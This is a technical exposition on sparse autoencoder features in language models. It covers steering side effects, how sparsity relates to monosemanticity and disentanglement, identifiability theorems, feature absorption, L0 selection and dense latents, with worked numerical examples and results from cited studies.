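A feature that correlates with a behaviour may do little to cause it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a test of features chosen for their strong statistical association with a model's answers. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with the feature. In 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the model, the association and the effect had opposite signs.

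Information about what a feature affects later in the network can help in choosing which feature to use for steering. In a preliminary experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model had to pick, from three to five similar features, the one that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355.

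Researchers would also like to know a feature's side effects in advance. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* starts from an approximation for small edits. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of a later feature $j$, adding $\alpha d_i$ changes it by about

$$\Delta\phi_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(x)\cdot d_i$$

This is the same interference sum, with the gradient as the reading vector. Computing it for every text and every later feature takes a lot of work, so the study looks for simpler warning signs. These include how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, which features are active together, and how much the direction directly changes the output scores.

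The study measured 300 features in each of four models and fitted a predictor to some of them. It then ranked the others and steered with them on new text. It measured side effects as the number of later features that shifted noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the model's output scores.

| Model | Features predicted to be clean | Features predicted to be messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 |
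| Pythia-70M | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictor helped most in Llama, where the features it favoured had 26 percent fewer side effects. The difference in Pythia could be due to chance, and the one in Gemma is small. The best warning sign of side effects was having close neighbours in GPT-2 but a large direct effect on the output in Llama, so a researcher would have to fit a new predictor for each model and SAE. The edits were also small, and shifts in later features are only a stand-in for changes in the text.

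The same approximation can help researchers design a vector with few side effects, instead of searching the dictionary for one. Let $g_j$ be the average gradient for later feature $j$, and let $t$ be the target. The vector that moves the target by a fixed amount while keeping the squared changes in the other features small is proportional to

$$v \propto \Big(\sum_{j\neq t} g_j g_j^\top + \rho I\Big)^{-1} g_t$$

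where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is a small number that keeps the vector from getting too long. If French and formality are the only two readings in the four-neuron example, this gives almost exactly the earlier edit $(3.61, 2.05, 2.71, 1.03)$, which left formality unchanged. The method can protect only features that the dictionary contains, and only while the edit is small enough for the approximation to hold.

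### Clean edits without few neurons

The profession classifier and partial suppression show that an edit can be quite selective without being neuron-sparse. Both edits work on vectors in the residual stream's space, which has no privileged basis, so their selectivity can't depend on how many entries are nonzero. A sparse code isn't essential either, since difference in means beat the average SAE feature in *AxBench* without a dictionary.

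Neuron-sparse edits aren't necessarily worse. Most of the neuron edits here deleted whole neurons or multiplied them by a constant, and partial suppression shows how much a gentler rule can improve the result. A fairer comparison would use partial suppression for MLP neurons too. In an SAE trained on MLP neurons, each feature has a vector over those neurons. Researchers could remove the vector's smallest entries step by step, restore the original effect on the target each time, and see whether the side effects grow or shrink.

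## How sparsity relates to monosemanticity and disentanglement

Sparsity, monosemanticity and disentanglement are three separate properties, though researchers often hope that a sparse feature will also have the other two. Neuron-sparsity concerns a vector's entries in one particular basis, monosemanticity concerns what makes a unit active, and disentanglement concerns whether factors can change separately.

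### Two definitions

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one meaning. The unit can be a neuron, an SAE feature or any other quantity computed from an activation vector. Whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on which texts the researcher checks and on how broad a single meaning may be, a point on which Cammarata and Nanda disagree.

Disentanglement applies to a set of factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual intuition that changing one factor of the data should change one factor of the representation. In practice, a "factor of the representation" is usually one coordinate.

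Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, propose a formal definition that uses subspaces instead. Suppose that an object on a grid can move sideways, move up or down, and change colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and each kind of change acts on only one of them:

$$(g_1,\dots,g_n)\cdot(v_1,\dots,v_n) = (g_1 v_1,\dots,g_n v_n)$$

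Here $g_1$ could be a sideways move and $v_1$ the part of the vector that represents horizontal position. Some factors can't be separated like this. The result of turning an object about two different axes depends on the order of the turns, so all rotations in three dimensions have to share a subspace.

The subspace definition of disentanglement from Higgins and colleagues allows any rotation of the axes. The other definition requires each factor to match one neuron, so a rotation can destroy disentanglement. This definition does imply neuron-sparsity, because every factor's vector must have a single nonzero entry. The subspace definition is more relevant to editing, because a linear reader depends on dot products, not on the axes.

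### Cases that separate the three properties

A vector with one nonzero entry can be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still had several meanings.

A polysemantic neuron can give better predictions than a monosemantic one. Suppose that exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time, and that each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

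A dense vector can be close to monosemantic. One SAE feature in the same study responds to Arabic script, and its unit-length vector has entries of 0.1 or more for at least 27 of the layer's 512 neurons. Arabic script makes up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, compared with 0.13 percent of the training tokens. The share is 98 percent for strong activations and 25 percent for the weakest.

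Two units can each be monosemantic and still be entangled when someone edits them. Let French have the direction $(1, 0)$ and Korean $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let each language's unit compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot x - 0.6)$$

French text, with $x = (1,0)$, activates only the French unit, and Korean text, with $x = (0.6, 0.8)$, activates only the Korean unit. English text, with $x = (0,0)$, activates neither. But if we steer English text by adding $2\,(1,0)$, the Korean unit's activation is $1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$, higher than its 0.4 on Korean text.

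Finally, features can be both disentangled and dense. In the earlier two-neuron example, a 45-degree rotation spread both features evenly over the neurons but left them orthogonal, so adding one still doesn't change the value read along the other.

### One meaning, many effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that features in real models can be monosemantic even when edits to them are entangled. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and tested SAE features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

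One of their scores measures whether a feature predicts only one concept. If $R_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s importance for predicting concept $j$, as a share of its total importance, the score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

With four concepts and a base-4 logarithm, $D_i$ is 1 if the feature predicts only one concept and 0 if it predicts all four equally well. This score, called "disentanglement" in the literature, is closer to what interpretability researchers mean by monosemanticity. A matching score, completeness, is high when only one feature predicts a concept.

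The SAE features scored high on disentanglement ($D$) but low on completeness. Most features predicted one concept, but a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance at detecting a concept.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense". They measured selectivity by dividing the size of the effect on the target value by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. At 0.25, the effects on the seven to nine other values added up to four times the effect on the target. A high $D$ score therefore didn't guarantee that steering would change the target without also changing other concepts.

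Two choices may have made the edits look worse. The researchers set each feature to five times its maximum normal activation, and they chose the features that best detect a concept, which aren't always the best ones for steering. When they steered with two features at once, the effects added up almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects didn't come from features interacting. Side effects caused by overlapping directions would add up in this way.

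### Rotations that the data can't reveal

Researchers still use sparsity to look for monosemantic and disentangled features, because without some extra assumption the data may fit many different sets of features equally well. Take two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ with standard Gaussian distributions. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, the new factors are

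$$t_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad t_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The two mixtures are also independent standard Gaussians. If $s_1$ is "French" and $s_2$ is "formal", a method that uses only the distribution cannot distinguish them from the mixtures. *DSReg* (2026) compares such a distribution to a ball.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, avoids the problem by assuming that the factors aren't Gaussian. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) cites a 1994 theorem by Comon showing that only the order and scale of the factors then remain unknown. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), one of the factors can be Gaussian.

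Comon's result assumes that the data are a linear mixture of the factors. Locatello and colleagues prove that if the mixture can be any non-linear function, independence alone is never enough to recover the factors. For any independent factors with a density, infinitely many fully entangled alternatives produce the same data. When they trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods, the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels.

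A sparse code is one way to choose among rotations. Suppose only one of the two factors is present at a time, so typical data points are $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. In the rotated coordinates these become $(2.12, -2.12)$ and $(1.41, 1.41)$. The sum of absolute values rises from 3 to 4.24 for the first point and from 2 to 2.83 for the second, so a penalty on this sum favours the original axes. With Gaussian factors, the average sum is the same at every angle, so the penalty has no effect on the choice. Sparse codes therefore help only if the true factors are sparse.

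Neuron-sparsity can help even with Gaussian factors. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, look for the mixing matrix with the fewest nonzero entries. Write the neurons as $x = As$, so that each column of $A$ is one factor's vector over the neurons. These two matrices produce exactly the same distribution of neuron activity:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.41&-1.41\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

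The first has two nonzero entries and the second has four, so looking for the sparsest matrix finds the first. But this doesn't always work. The next two matrices are also rotated versions of each other and have three nonzero entries each:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.41&0\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

### What the recovery theorems need

Zheng and colleagues give a condition that rules out such ties. For any group of factors, the number of neurons the group uses, minus the rank of the table that marks which factors share which neurons, must be larger than the number of neurons that any one factor in the group uses. If two factors use three neurons each and share one, the group uses five, and $5 - 1 = 4$ is more than 3. The tied example fails the condition because the group uses two neurons, and $2 - 1 = 1$ is no more than the number the first factor uses.

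The theorem also requires that the nonzero entries have no special relationship to each other and that there are at least as many neurons as factors. It therefore gives some support to looking for neuron-sparse vectors, but not in a layer with superposition, where factors outnumber neurons.

Theorems about sparse codes allow more features than dimensions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that every activation vector combines at most $k$ of $m$ dictionary directions, and that no two codes with at most $k$ active features give the same vector. They prove that, with enough examples, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data using at most $k$ features per example must have the same directions, apart from order and scale.

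*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes the condition on the directions as

$$k < \frac{\mathrm{spark}(D)}{2}$$

where the spark is the smallest number of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary $D$. For the five features that form a pentagon in two dimensions, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3 and only one feature may be active at a time.

"Enough examples" can be a very large number. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses $k+1$ random examples of every possible combination of $k$ features:

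$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

For 100 features with five active at a time, this is about 450 million examples. Fewer may be enough, but a more basic problem is that some combinations of features never occur in real text.

An SAE also has to find the right codes with a simple encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution for a simplified SAE in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains at most one feature. In real text, many features are present at once, and some always occur with others.

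### When a general feature goes silent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pressure for sparse codes produces the wrong features when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the feature "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S".

Let $p$ and $q$ be orthogonal directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The activation vector for "short" is $p + q$, and for other words that start with S it is $p$. An SAE can represent "short" in two ways:

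| Dictionary directions | Code for "short" | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | $1\cdot p + 1\cdot q$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ | $1.41\cdot(p+q)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes rebuild the vector perfectly, but the second is sparser. To use it, the encoder must switch off the general feature for "short", which it can do by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}((p-q)\cdot x)$. This is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short", where the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

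The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, a feature that seems to represent "starts with S" responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", which activates a separate feature instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's cosine, but its activation is about five times as strong. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect if the probe's direction was removed from it beforehand.

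Zeroing the "starts with S" feature would therefore change nothing on the word "short", while zeroing the "short" feature would also remove the information about its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

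A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which is less harmful. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Each narrower feature can be monosemantic, but editing the whole concept then means editing all of them.

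### How many features should be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting the wrong L0, the average number of active features, gives wrong features, although researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of choice.

Suppose half of the texts that mention Paris also mention France, the two features have orthogonal directions of length 1, and the SAE may use only one feature per text. With the correct direction for Paris, the squared error is 0 when Paris appears alone and 1 when France appears too, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the Paris direction about 32 degrees towards France reduces the average to 0.19. Reducing the error therefore pushes the "Paris" feature to partly represent France. If two features rarely occur together, each learned direction instead gains a negative component of the other.

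Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature the SAE learned was a mixture, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 could therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct one.

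With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but it still got many of them right. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar result from another experiment with 128 known features. Raising the number of active features from 20 to 50 reduced the share recovered from 98.4 to 23.4 percent.

The true L0 of a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by measuring how strongly features that should be inactive project onto ordinary activation vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, the estimate agreed with the L0 at which small groups of SAE features worked best as probes. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

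### Features that are often active

Most SAEs also contain features that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. They are dense in how often they activate, whatever the density of their vectors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these features are artifacts of training. They removed the features' subspace from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of less frequent features didn't have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model.

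Some features that are active on many tokens track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which matters for almost every prediction. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and ablating one of the two made the model more certain. Others affect words according to their first letter. For one feature active on 16 percent of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.

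Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative.

Another group of features is useful to the model but has no obvious fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these features seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another text the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs, a judge model could usually match the new text to examples from the same passage, and 2 to 5 percent of cases were unclear. When the examples came from other passages, 53 to 80 percent were unclear. The features may mark whichever topic is current, or they may have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

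### Animals and attributes

Sometimes the same activations have two good descriptions, and a sparsity criterion selects one only because it is sparser. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a combination of these attributes. With only size and furriness, an elephant might be $(5, 0.5)$ and a rabbit $(0.5, 4)$.

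The elephant's activation vector can then be written as either "one unit of elephant" or "5 units of size plus 0.5 of furriness". Adding the two descriptions would count the same vector twice. A penalty on active features favours the animal dictionary, because it needs only one per animal.

The model may use both the animal and the attribute descriptions. One part could look up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction, while another could predict allergies by reading furriness. Predicting allergies would need connections to as many as 1,000 features in the animal dictionary, and looking up a fact about elephants would need connections to up to 50 in the attribute dictionary.

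One objection is that the attributes are the true features and this model has no real elephant feature, because it can't represent a tiny elephant without making the vector less like an elephant. The reply is that the elephant direction is still special if parts of the model respond to it in particular, and that a description using only attributes would leave this out.

A dictionary of attributes, such as size and furriness, and a dictionary of animals could both be monosemantic, but they support different edits. Adding the size feature doesn't change furriness, but it changes how much the vector resembles each animal. Replacing the elephant feature with the rabbit feature changes both size and furriness. Whether an edit is clean therefore depends on which factors should stay fixed. Higgins and colleagues likewise define disentanglement only relative to a chosen division into factors.

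### Measuring monosemanticity

Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether SAE features are more monosemantic than the coordinates of the hidden state in Gemma 2 2B. For each category of text, they took the 50 features or coordinates with the highest average activation and checked how many the categories shared. Across four news topics, the overlap was about 30 percent for hidden-state coordinates and about 10 percent for an SAE with 16,000 features.

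But a unit can be active for two categories at clearly different strengths. Their second measure therefore compares whole distributions of activations. If $f_i$ is a unit's distribution for category $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits, the separability score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, a binary unit that is on for 90 percent of sports stories and 10 percent of political ones scores 0.73.

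The table compares average separability with the selectivity of partial suppression. Selectivity is measured as before but written as a fraction instead of in percentage points. The numbers are from the 2025 version of the paper and differ somewhat from those in the 2026 version.

| Task | Hidden state: separability, selectivity | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.26, 0.38 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.60 |
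| News topics | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.43, 0.24 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.68, 0.40 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.18, 0.27 | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.64 |

Both SAEs scored higher than the hidden state on every task, and partial suppression was more selective with them. The pattern is weaker between the two SAEs. On SST-2, the larger SAE had much lower separability but removed the concept more selectively.

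The SAEs' advantage is much less reliable when units are set to zero. On the two film-review tasks, the SAEs' selectivity was then 0.002 or less, lower than the hidden state's, even though the SAEs had higher separability.

Making the code sparser usually raised separability. But cutting the active features from 116 to 55 on SST-2 lowered it by 18 percent, and cutting them from 48 to 15 on IMDB lowered it by 11.5 percent.

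The measure favours SAEs because it gives a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one category, which can happen by chance when a feature is active on only a few texts. It also checks only the categories in the data set, so a unit that perfectly separates positive film reviews from negative ones could still respond to many unrelated things in other text.
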